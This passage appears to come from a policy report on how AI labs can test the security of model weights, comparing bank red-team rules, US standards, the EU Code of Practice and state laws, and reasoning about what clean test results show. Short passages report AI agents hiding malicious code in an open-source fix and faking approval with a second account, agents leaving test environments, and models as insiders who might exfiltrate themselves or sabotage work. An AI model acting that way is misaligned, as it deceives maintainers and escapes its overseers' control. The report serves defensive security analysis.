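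The regulators also publish what they learn without naming firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), for example, draws on recent tests across the sector. This partly answers the objection that publishing any results would help attackers, because readers can learn which kinds of defence commonly fail without finding out which bank has the problem. It would be much harder to keep AI labs anonymous, though, because there are only a handful of leading ones.

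### What the minimum numbers buy

The EU's technical standard is quite specific about external testers:

- The team has a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming.
- At least two more testers have two years' experience each.
- Together they have taken part in at least five earlier assignments of this kind.
- The firm provides at least five references and carries insurance against misconduct and negligence.
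- The team's skills include writing exploits, physical break-ins and deceiving staff, and it knows the client's business.

These rules are easy to check, which is their main advantage over RAND's phrase "extremely capable", but they are much less demanding. A manager with five years' experience and two colleagues with two years each could still be a fairly ordinary team, because years of experience are a poor measure of the ability to find new flaws. DORA also asks for testers "of the highest suitability and reputability", but this is as hard to measure as RAND's wording.

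The smallest bank test the law allows, with three people working full time for 12 weeks, takes 36 person-weeks, or a little over eight person-months. That is about a fifth of the effort in a four-month operation by OC3 attackers, whom SL3 should stop, which takes 40 person-months. It is still nine times the effort of a test by two people over two weeks.

The bank's testers get some help that real criminals don't, since another firm has gathered intelligence for them and they can ask for leg-ups. But they have to stay within the law and report every week. Twelve weeks seems a reasonable minimum for an advanced test, and the EU standard requires the length to be proportionate to the test's scope and complexity. The size of the team should depend on the attacker it is meant to imitate.

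Under DORA, some firms may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves, they hire external testers for every third test, and the intelligence provider is always external. The internal testers must have worked for the firm or its group for the previous 12 months. The largest banks, those that the ECB classifies as significant, must use external testers every time. An AI lab whose weights would be valuable to a foreign state seems closer to these banks.

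DORA's three-year interval between tests is the figure that fits an AI lab least well, because a lab might train several generations of models and move to a new data centre in that time. DORA lets authorities require more frequent tests based on a firm's risk, so an AI version of the rule could keep the structure and shorten the interval.

### Whether a lab could run a bank's test

The requirement to test live systems is probably the biggest practical difficulty. Regulators have a good reason for it, because a replica may lack the forgotten accounts and hurried repairs that make a real network vulnerable. CBEST makes exceptions only for legal or ethical constraints. But the European Commission acknowledges that live tests can crash or damage systems, or disclose data. The harm could be more lasting at a lab, which cannot recall leaked weights, than at a bank, which can usually restart a server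 or restore a database.

A lab can still run a live test of most of the route to its weights. Testers would attack its real office network, login system and weight interface, and their target, or flag, would be a worthless file protected by the same controls as the weights.

The EU standard also requires testers to remove any back doors they installed, delete the passwords they captured and tell the client which accounts they compromised once the test is over. Their tools must have limits that prevent them from running outside the agreed systems and dates. A lab that is nervous about inviting outsiders could copy these rules into its contract almost unchanged.

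DORA's testers receive help, called a leg-up, only when they cannot advance and have no other reasonable way to continue. This is more cautious than RAND's expanded access, which gives testers a good deal of inside access from the start.

A lab that wants to start with a black-box stage could list the code and credentials as planned leg-ups and set a date on which the team receives them regardless of its progress. The EU standard already requires the test plan to include deadlines for leg-ups, so this would be a small change to an existing procedure.

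Labs also depend on cloud companies, and DORA addresses a similar problem at banks. If a test at a shared supplier might harm the supplier's other customers, DORA lets several financial firms take part in one *pooled test*, in which the supplier hires the testers and one of the firms directs them. Labs that rent machines from the same company could do the same. Without a pooled test, a lab whose contract forbids it from testing its cloud provider's systems will have to leave out a large part of the route to its weights.

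### Penetration testing in American government standards

American government standards generally require more frequent but less demanding tests than DORA does. They are based on *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its penetration-testing control, CA-8, lets each organisation decide how often to test and which systems to include.

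NIST also offers three enhancements to CA-8. CA-8(1) requires independent testers. CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises that simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise the organisation, and CA-8(3) adds announced or unannounced attempts to get past a building's physical controls. Together, the enhancements cover several of the things that RAND asks for at SL3, but an organisation can comply with plain CA-8 without adopting any of the three.

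RAND cites two American programmes that supply some of the missing details. One is FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its High baseline is for the most sensitive unclassified data. The version based on the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue requires independent penetration tests at least once a year, as well as red-team exercises, but sets no minimum length comparable to DORA's 12 weeks.

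The other programme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Defense Department uses for its contractors. At Level 3, the highest, a contractor must run a penetration test at least once a year or when the system's security changes significantly. The tests combine automated scanning with improvised attacks by experts. Government assessors check Level 3 contractors every three years.

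The rule about significant changes is worth adopting, because a lab that tested its weight store in January and rebuilt it in March shouldn't have to wait until the next January to learn whether the new version is secure. Apart from that rule, CMMC's requirement is close to routine testing. A short annual test by capable people could satisfy it but fail most of RAND's six conditions.

FedRAMP approval also applies to a defined cloud service, whose boundary the provider draws. Suppose the imaginary lab gets a High approval for a version of its API that government agencies use. The testers have to examine what is inside that boundary, but the research machines where the lab trains its next model may well be outside it. The approval would be good evidence that the government service is secure, but little evidence that the unreleased weights are.

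### The EU's Code of Practice for AI

The EU also has testing rules written for AI developers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

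Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first has to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences "are intended to protect against". The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

This wording is close to RAND's OC3, which also combines criminal groups with insiders. A signatory that took the first two items seriously would be aiming for something like SL3. The third item is much vaguer. A lab could reasonably conclude that it should expect attacks by foreign states, and so aim for SL4 or beyond, or it could conclude that its current models don't yet attract such attacks. Under the Code, labs are to consider what their models can do now and are expected to do, but they make the decision themselves.

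The Code then lists measures for checking that the defences meet the goal. Four of them involve testing:

- regular security reviews by independent outsiders, if the lab's internal expertise is inadequate
- frequent red-teaming, to check the controls on network and physical access and to find gaps
- competitive bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
- periodic integrity testing of staff, to check the defences against insiders

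The list also includes secure channels for outsiders to report flaws, software that detects intrusions, and a team that responds to alerts.

The red-teaming required here tests infrastructure. The Code covers jailbreaks elsewhere, under the evaluation of safety measures, so a lab cannot use its jailbreak tests to meet this requirement. The Code also treats an AI model as a possible insider that might copy itself out or sabotage the lab's work, and calls for sandboxes as one defence. RAND's 2024 definition of an insider concerns people. The EU's broader definition looks sensible after the incidents of July 2026.

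Integrity testing is unusual, and the Code doesn't define it. It presumably means staging a situation to see whether employees break the rules. A red team that starts with an employee's credentials assumes that somebody has taken a bribe, and an integrity test could give the lab some idea of how likely that is. Integrity tests could also damage trust among honest staff, so a lab would have to design them carefully.

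The main weakness of the Code's testing measures is the qualifications attached to them. The reviews, red-teaming and bounties are required only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", and the Code gives no figure for "frequent" or "regular". A lab that considers its own security team adequate could argue that it needs no external review. That argument would be weak, since the team would probably be judging its own expertise. RAND, by contrast, requires an outside review as early as SL2.

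Labs may also phase in the measures as their models become more capable. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the replacement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

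In return for this flexibility, the Code requires a fairly detailed explanation. Before releasing a model, a lab that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its defences and how they meet the goal. The report must also say how far the defences match recognised guidance, such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the Code gives as an example. If an outsider has reviewed the lab's security, the lab includes the reviewer's findings as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, the lab generally has to update its own report at least every six months.

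The Code is one of the few places where RAND's benchmark has an official use. A lab doesn't have to reach any particular level, but it may have to explain to a regulator how its defences compare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account at the time of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

The Commission has had full enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still show by some other means that it complies with the Act.

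The AI Office's ability to judge a lab's weight security depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter praised the people the office had hired but warned that it needed many more, and recommended 100 for its AI safety unit. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

There are so few companies that the EU could supervise their tests as closely as it does those of banks. If 15 companies each had a threat-led test every three years, the authorities would oversee five a year. The technical standard for banks calls for one test manager and at least one alternate per test, so this would take about ten people even if nobody worked on two tests. It would be harder to find people with the right skills than to pay them.

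### State laws and newer benchmarks

So far, American state law has mainly required labs to explain their security. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

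California's law doesn't prescribe a penetration test, a red-team exercise or a security level. A developer could comply by clearly describing fairly weak defences. But a large developer cannot legally make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, so a promise of annual external red-teaming has legal weight once it is in the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

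RAND's later work hasn't settled what counts as advanced either. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues does not change the 2024 definitions for weights. A lab that wants a measurable standard for testing its weight security today has to assemble one from several sources.

### The six conditions in other regimes

The bank tests come closest to RAND's advanced red-teaming, although DORA does not require giving testers the equivalent of a lab's full design documents, code and credentials from the start. The bank tests add secrecy, deadlines and official supervision, which RAND leaves out. The table combines DORA and CBEST because their methods are very similar.

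| RAND's condition | Bank tests (DORA and CBEST) | NIST CA-8 and FedRAMP High | CMMC Level 3 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite external team | Partly. DORA sets minimum experience but lets some firms use their own staff. CBEST requires accredited outside firms. | Partly. FedRAMP requires independent testers, but not elite ones. | Partly. Experts take part, but they can be employees. | Partly. Outside reviews depend on whether internal expertise is adequate. |
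| Substantial funding | No budget, but at least 12 weeks of attack under DORA and about 14 under CBEST | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Access to design and code | Not required by DORA, but possible as a leg-up | Partly. NIST's guidance describes analysis based on full knowledge of the system. | Not specified | Not specified |
| Employee credentials | Possible as a leg-up or in an insider scenario | Not specified in CA-8 | Not specified | Not specified |
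| Expanded access on request | Partly. DORA's testers get leg-ups when they are stuck. | Not specified in CA-8 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Attention to the weights and their authentication | No, but a lab could make the weights a flag | Only if the weights are inside the tested boundary | Only if the weights are on a system that the certification covers | Partly. The goal covers model theft, and red-teaming covers network and physical access. |
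| What the regime adds to RAND's six | Threat intelligence, secrecy, live systems, a report by the defenders, a repair plan and an attestation | Tests at least once a year under FedRAMP | Tests every year or after major changes, and government assessment | Integrity tests of staff, and a report to a regulator |

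## What a test result shows, and for how long

A lab can follow the strictest of these rules and still not know what to conclude when its testers fail. Suppose the imaginary lab hires ten good people from outside, gives them the code and several logins, and asks them to steal a worthless file that sits behind the same controls as the weights. After four months they don't have it. The lab would like to say that a criminal syndicate, or anyone else in RAND's grade OC3, would fail too. That follows only if four things are true:

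- The team was about as capable as the attackers it stood in for.
- The scope included every route those attackers might use.
- The team had enough time and money to find a route if one existed.
- The system is still the one that the team tested.

All four are matters of degree, so it helps to put numbers on them, even invented ones.

### What a clean result is worth

If 50 of 100 labs each have a route to the weights that an attacker could use, and their red teams find an existing route 80 per cent of the time, the teams will find 40 routes and miss 10. They will also find nothing at the 50 labs that have no route, so 10 of the 60 labs with a clean result, or 17 per cent, will still have one. Weaker teams that find an existing route only 20 per cent of the time would miss 40, so 40 of the 90 labs with a clean result, or 44 per cent, would still have one. A clean result from a weaker team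 therefore lowers the chance that a lab has a route only slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the chance beforehand that a route exists and *d* is the team's chance of finding it, the chance that a route remains after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). All the figures in this table are invented:

| Chance of a route before the test | Chance that the team finds an existing route | Chance of a route after a clean result |
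| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 40% (an 80% team, with half of the possible routes out of scope) | 38% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |

As the last row shows, a badly run lab can pass a test by an excellent team and still be more likely to have a route than a better-run lab that has never run a test.

The lab can't observe the team's chance of finding a route, but can estimate it by planting flaws. If someone hides 10 realistic weaknesses in a replica of the weight store and the team finds 8, 80 per cent is a fair guess for flaws of that kind. Hiring two teams that work separately gives another estimate. Say one finds 8 flaws, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of the total. That suggests 20 flaws, of which the two teams together found 14. Both estimates are likely to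 be too optimistic, because people plant flaws they can think of, and two teams tend to find the same easy ones.

The chance that a route exists is also higher than the chance that somebody uses it. A syndicate might miss the route, which is probably harder to find than most because a good team has already missed it. But more than one syndicate can try. RAND scores the feasibility of each attack for a single operation, and notes that the odds of at least one success grow with the number of attempts. If each operation had a 10 per cent chance of success, an invented figure, then the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded would be 65 per cent. Real attempts aren't that independent, since an obstacle that stops one group will often stop the next.

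### Whether the testers could stand in for the attackers

No single red team can match the grade OC3, because it includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and RAND scored each attack for whichever member of the grade is best at it. The team would have to exploit software as well as a syndicate does and know the weight interface as well as a researcher who uses it every day.

A lab can give its testers what they lack, including conversations with people who know the interface. This works less well for attack techniques. RAND expects capable attackers to have some that no defender has heard of, so the lab can only start its testers from the position such a technique would give an attacker and see what they can do from there.

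It is harder to give testers an attacker's patience. In the SolarWinds hack, which Nevo described in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, a group thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed them. The malware stayed dormant for around two weeks before contacting its controllers, and the intruders had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. Testers in a four-month exercise can't wait for a supplier to send out a compromised update, or for a researcher to get into debt and become open to bribery.

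Testers can start from a position that a patient attacker would eventually reach, such as having already compromised a supplier's update. Their report can also show whether they ran out of ideas or time. If the last new finding came in week 5 of a 16-week test, another month would probably have added little. But if it came in week 16, the testers may have stopped finding problems only because their contract ended.

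### Routes that nobody put in the scope

A test's scope includes only the systems someone thinks to list, and someone adapting a bank's scope for an AI lab could easily leave out the software and hardware specific to AI. Nevo considers machine-learning software "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. The firmware of the specialised chips usually goes unaudited, and some widely used tools come with a warning that they aren't meant for secure environments.

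Contractors are another gap. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets a program send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access was open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

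A penetration test of the customer API would have missed this. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own account, points out that the access ran through the vendors' environment, not the production API. Anthropic's February risk report hadn't counted the company's human-feedback platforms as a risk surface, so a test scoped from that report would have omitted them too. RAND's list of ways to reach weights would have been a better starting point, because it includes vendors with access to information. SL3 requires such suppliers to be about as secure as the lab.

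The incident is evidence about how well a lab knows its own attack surface and how quickly it notices an intruder. It doesn't show that the weights were exposed. A key lets its holder use a model, and RAND's levels exclude the misuse of legitimate interfaces. The 90-minute response was fast, but the several weeks are the better measure of detection, and they ended only because an outsider raised the problem.

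There may have been a second case. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that month that a group from an online forum had gained access to Mythos using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly found the model using details from a data breach at another company. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that this incident went beyond the contractor's system. The reported methods differ from those in the first case, so these could be two incidents or two accounts of the same one.

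Anthropic also found that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody could see the gap in the logs. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, months after publishing its assessment of what the risk had been in February, it changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because of what it had since learned. The company also said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is how a lab should respond when one of its premises turns out to be false.

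A test can also cover less than its description suggests. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of the first version could easily have given the result too much weight.

A lab can reduce the problem by defining the scope as a goal, with anything that leads to the weights in scope unless a written exception rules it out. It could also have the testers map its systems before they see its own map. Any system that appears only on the testers' map is itself a finding. The lab would still need its vendors' permission to test their systems, but the written exceptions would show which vendors refused.

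### Break-ins and empty reports

If the testers steal the worthless file, they have proved that a route to it existed at that time from their starting point, whereas a test that finds no route can't prove that none existed. The theft doesn't show how likely a real group was to find the same route, and the lab learns little about other routes by fixing that one. If anything, the lab should be more suspicious of the rest of the system, because the people who made one such mistake may well have made more.

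A report with no findings is ambiguous. The system may be very secure, the team may have been weak, the scope may have excluded anything worth attacking, or the lab may have persuaded the testers to leave things out. A report with forty minor findings and no theft is better evidence of security, because the findings show where the team looked and that it was able to find flaws.

How the team failed also matters. If the defenders caught the team on the ninth day and shut it out, the lab has good evidence that its monitoring works, but no evidence about the defences the team had not yet reached.

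### Testing each layer alone

RAND addresses that last problem by requiring independent security layers, each of which the lab believes would hold even if every other defence had failed. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers must examine each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

Suppose the imaginary lab's first layer is the gateway and login system in front of the weight store, and its second is a limit on how much data can leave the store, whoever is logged in. A team that never gets through the gateway can't find out whether the output limit works. So under RAND's rule, testers in another part of the exercise start behind the gateway and try to get data past the limit.

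Someone at the lab could object that this is too harsh, because the remaining layer would have kept the thief out. But the lab has two layers precisely because it can't be sure of either, and once one is broken it is a single surprise away from losing the weights. The rule does have an odd effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing against a given attacker and that the failures are independent:

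| Level | Layers | Chance that every layer fails | Chance that at least one fails, and so the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | 2 | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| SL4 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 34% |
| SL5 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | 57% |

So a lab that adds layers of defense should expect to fail more tests even as it becomes far safer, and a raw count of failures would make its security look worse.

The tiny numbers in the third column hold only if the layers fail independently, which is hard to achieve. RAND's SL1 benchmark, for example, recommends a single sign-on system, because fewer ways to log in mean fewer things to attack. If the gateway and the controls for the output limit both rely on that system, anyone who takes it over defeats both layers at once. With a 2 per cent chance of such a takeover, the chance of total failure can't fall below 2 per cent, however many layers the lab adds behind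 the same login. Looking for what the layers share may be the most valuable thing testers can do here.

If a red team tries to copy out a worthless file that stands in for the model's weights, getting a tenth of it past the limit should count as success. A thief may not need the whole file, because a model can still perform decently when its weights are stored at much lower precision, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. Under its suggested quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, someone who controlled 50 accounts would need 20 months to copy a 1 TB model, but only two months to copy a tenth of it.

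### Attackers with AI

RAND defined its attacker grades in 2024 in terms of people, time and money. If the lone professional of OC2 can now direct AI agents that do much of the work, the same budget may support an operation closer to the grade above. A red team that imitated the 2024 version would then have tested the lab against a weaker attacker than it now faces.

Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company concludes that attackers can work faster, against more of a target's systems and with fewer resources. The SolarWinds case suggests why this would matter. The intruders had a way into 18,000 organisations but planted malware in only a little over 200, and a person controlled each attack by hand. They chose valuable targets, presumably in part because they had too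 few people to attack more, and agents could ease that shortage.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute saw such agents act against real targets without instructions to do so. According to ai.rud.is, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, removing their normal safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine fix with malicious code hidden inside, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

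That last detail is relevant to AI labs because SL3 relies on a second person to approve changes to sensitive code. The rule protects the code only to the extent that the lab can be sure the second account belongs to a different person, and a red team can test that.

The same results also support a more sceptical view. The models acted against real targets in only 8 per cent of the runs, and the agent in the most serious case had picked the wrong project. The institute did not test whether a model could get through a defended network to a protected file, and an open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers is much easier to attack than a weight store. Defenders can also use AI, and ordinary criminals can't switch off the safeguards on a company's best model. Anthropic found malicious activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, although it could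 report only what it detected.

AI also helps with some attacks far more than with others. It can speed up the search for flaws in code and the writing of deceptive messages. It seems to do much less for someone who wants to bribe a guard or break into a data centre. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, and at least one of its scores for software attacks has very likely risen since. The scores for physical attacks may have barely moved. A lab with limited money should therefore repeat the software part of an old test first.

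How soon criminals get today's best AI capabilities depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters. Suppose these models trail the best closed ones by eight months, another invented number. A red team that used the best closed model in January, with its safeguards off, would then have tested the lab against roughly what a criminal could download in September. A red team that used no AI would already have been behind the attackers. The lag therefore gives a rough estimate of how long the part of a result that depends on AI tools stays valid.

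The further freely available models lag behind the labs' own, the more time labs have to repair what their models find, and the longer test results stay valid. The blogger at ai.rud.is thinks GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which would put the lag near zero, but offers this as an aside, without measurements. Even with an equally capable model, a criminal needs computing power and enough skill to direct the model, so criminals probably lag further behind the labs than the freely available models do.

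On balance, the 2024 grades are still useful as descriptions of budgets, but a 2024 test against one of those budgets is no longer good evidence about software attacks. Although the level's definition hasn't changed, a lab has to do more to meet it, because it must stop whatever ten professionals with $1 million can do today.

### AI models as the red team

If attackers use AI, labs will want to use it in testing too, as OpenAI has begun to do in AI-assisted security sprints. RAND wrote its condition for an elite external team with people in mind, but the condition depends on what the team can do, not on its members' careers. An AI system that could do what an OC3 group does would arguably meet the capability requirement.

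Lack of independence is a bigger obstacle. When a lab attacks its own systems with its own model, no third party is involved, and the model may share blind spots with the system it tests. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake when it writes code, it may well overlook it when it attacks that code. A model from another company would help, but the lab would have to expose its most sensitive code to a competitor's model.

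Shared blind spots also limit how much repeated runs can show. If a model finds an existing route 20 per cent of the time, like the weak team above, and its runs are independent, ten runs would find the route 89 per cent of the time. Ten clean runs would then cut the chance that a route remains from 50 to 10 per cent. But the 20 per cent could also mean that the model always finds one route in five and never finds the others. In that case, ten clean runs would show no more than one, which leaves the chance at 44 per cent. The lab can find out which is closer to the truth by planting flaws and checking whether later runs find any that the first one missed.

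Giving an AI tester an employee's credentials also creates a new insider risk. The agent that picked the wrong open-source project would have been a liability on a red team, because red-teamers must stay in scope. Agents have already left their test environments at two labs, and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, questioned in a letter whether Anthropic had failed to detect this for months. A lab would want a person to approve any step that touched a live system, and these approvals would use up some of the time that AI saves.

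For now, AI testing fits RAND's other requirements better. SL3 also calls for continuous penetration testing by the lab's own security team, and a model can repeat the same attacks every night. At SL4, RAND already asks for software that keeps trying to extract information from the protected servers. An outside team of experts that uses AI could meet the elite-team condition and would probably be stronger than one without it. A model working alone can't yet bribe an employee or pick a lock, so it would leave a good part of SL3 untested.

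### How long a result stays valid

AI labs change their systems quickly, adding data centres, connecting new suppliers and giving new agents access to their code. In Anthropic's account of its own weight security, as summarised by ai.rud.is, the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than defences, and thinks stealing the weights becomes more attractive when companies close easier ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully. All three trends would weaken an old test result even if nobody at the lab made a mistake.

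Small monthly risks add up. Suppose that after the excellent team's test there is a 17 per cent chance that a route exists, and each month's changes add a 3 per cent chance of a new one. The chance that the lab has a route rises to 42 per cent after a year and 44 per cent after about 13 months, the same as on the first day after the weak team's clean result. The 3 per cent rate is invented, but a lab that knows how many serious flaws its own reviews find each month could replace it with a real one.

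A lab can make a test result last longer by keeping the code that can touch the weights small and stable. Under SL3, labs should minimise this code, and a few thousand lines that rarely change are much easier to keep tested than a whole network. They should also keep a "gold image", a protected reference copy of the software that guards the weights, and frequently compare it with the software actually running. If the lab keeps the copy that its red team attacked, it can show months later that the software is still the same, or exactly which parts have changed and need another test. The comparison can't reveal a new supplier or a careless new administrator, so it only partly supports the assumption that nothing has changed since the test.

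Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months, which suggests it thinks its conclusions need review about that often. A full advanced exercise can take that long, so a lab can't run one for every report. A reasonable compromise would be a full exercise every year, a targeted retest after any major change to the weight store or its login system, and automated attacks in between. A clean result should count for little if it is more than a year old and the lab has since built a new data centre.

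## How to judge a lab's public statements about its testing

Outsiders almost never see a red team's report, so they have to decide how much a line in a safety policy or a paragraph in a blog post supports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, acknowledges that it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker goes through RAND's levels and then turns to a personal estimate, apparently of where labs stand, since this "is of course not publicly stated anywhere".

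Labs do make statements about their testing, though, and a reader can grade those.

### A scale for the evidence

Six levels cover nearly everything a lab might publish. The examples are from the imaginary lab.

| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing said | The lab's security page doesn't mention testing. |
| Promise | "We will commission external red-teaming every year." |
| Claim that testing happened | "An outside firm red-teamed our systems this spring." |
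| Description of team, scope and access | "Nine outside testers had our code and a researcher's login, and tried to copy a dummy weight file." |
| Findings and fixes | "They reached the file once, through a supplier's account. We closed that route in May." |
| Attestation by a named outsider | A named firm signs a statement that the account above is accurate. |

The levels rank how much a reader can check, not how secure the lab is, since a lab could publish findings from a weak red team or say nothing about an excellent one. Attestation differs from the other levels because it adds credibility instead of detail. If an auditor attests only that "a test took place", readers can believe that but still know nothing about the testers. The top grade should therefore go only to the specific facts that an outsider has confirmed.

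Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks a promise in its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A red-team exercise on the scale of an OC3 operation could cost about as much, so a reluctant lab might not run one just to avoid the fine.

### Applying the scale to the six conditions

Most statements cover one or two of RAND's conditions for advanced red-teaming and leave out the rest, so a single overall grade would hide the gaps. A reader can instead take a statement apart in five steps:

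1. Split it into separate claims.
2. Match each claim to the condition it concerns, if any, and note its level on the scale.
3. Mark a condition "not met" only if the lab has published something that rules it out.
4. Mark a condition "not disclosed" if the lab has published nothing that settles it either way.
5. Write down the date of the test and the systems it covered, or that the lab gave neither.

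If the imaginary lab writes that its own security staff ran the exercise, the condition on an external team is "not met". If it writes only that "experts" ran it, the condition is "not disclosed". Either mark leaves a claim to SL3 unsupported. The lab can clear up "not disclosed" by saying who ran the exercise, but "not met" requires another test, run by an external team.

How much a lab's silence about its testing should worry a reader depends on how often other labs describe theirs. Suppose half of all labs run advanced tests, and 60 per cent of those labs describe their testing in public, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A silent lab then has a 33 per cent chance of running advanced tests, down from 50. But if only 10 per cent of the labs with advanced tests and 5 per cent of the others describe their testing, silence lowers the chance only to 49 per cent. These figures are invented,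 but the second case is probably closer to the present situation, so silence about weight security is weak evidence that a lab tests badly.

### One statement, phrase by phrase

The red-teaming requirement in Anthropic's 2025 security standard is a good example because it is short and unusually specific about the testers. Anthropic has since replaced the policy, so this example doesn't describe its current position.

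| What Anthropic wrote, in paraphrase | What it supports | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It expects its audits to include this testing. | The statement concerns the future, and "expect" is weaker than "will". | Promise, for everything below |
| The testing is periodic. | None of the six conditions. Anthropic gives no interval, so a reader can't tell how old a result might get. | No date |
| The testing is independent. | Part of the condition on an external team. An internal group that doesn't report to the security team might also count as independent. | Promise, in part |
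| It is broad in scope. | Possibly the condition on the weights and their authentication, but Anthropic doesn't name the weight interface. | Not disclosed |
| Expert red-teamers do it, who are well known in the industry and have won recognition in competitive challenges. | The rest of the condition on an elite external team. | Promise |

Anthropic therefore promised to meet most of one condition and disclosed nothing definite about the other five: funding, design and code, employee credentials, expanded access, and special attention to the weight interface. The statement rules out none of these five, so none is rated "not met".

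Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic referred to planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory.

Anthropic has also said elsewhere that it runs red-team exercises and penetration tests on its infrastructure. This goes further than a promise because it claims that testing happened, but it doesn't say who did the testing. Only the promise mentions renowned, independent experts, and Anthropic hasn't linked it to these tests, so the two statements together don't establish that such experts carried them out.

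### Common misreadings

Readers often mistake jailbreak tests for security tests, and misleading labels make this mistake easy. One of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators is titled "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", but the Future of Life Institute defines it as incentives for reporting problems "specific to AI model behavior". A company could do well on this indicator with a bounty that excluded all its servers. The quickest check is to ask what the testers needed to obtain to succeed. If the answer is a forbidden reply from the model, the result is not evidence of protection against weight theft.

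A SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate is useful evidence that a company has working security routines, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls for security and related matters. An ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor found the organisation follows an international standard for managing information security. The auditor may also look at the results of a penetration test, but neither scheme requires a skilled team to imitate a criminal group that wants the weights. RAND lists compliance with standards separately from red-teaming, and SL3 calls for both. A lab at that level implements the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and has an advanced red team attack the result.

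A lab that announces a bug bounty has met one item of the SL2 benchmark, because RAND sets no minimum scope or reward. Readers can't conclude anything more from the announcement until the lab publishes the bounty's terms.

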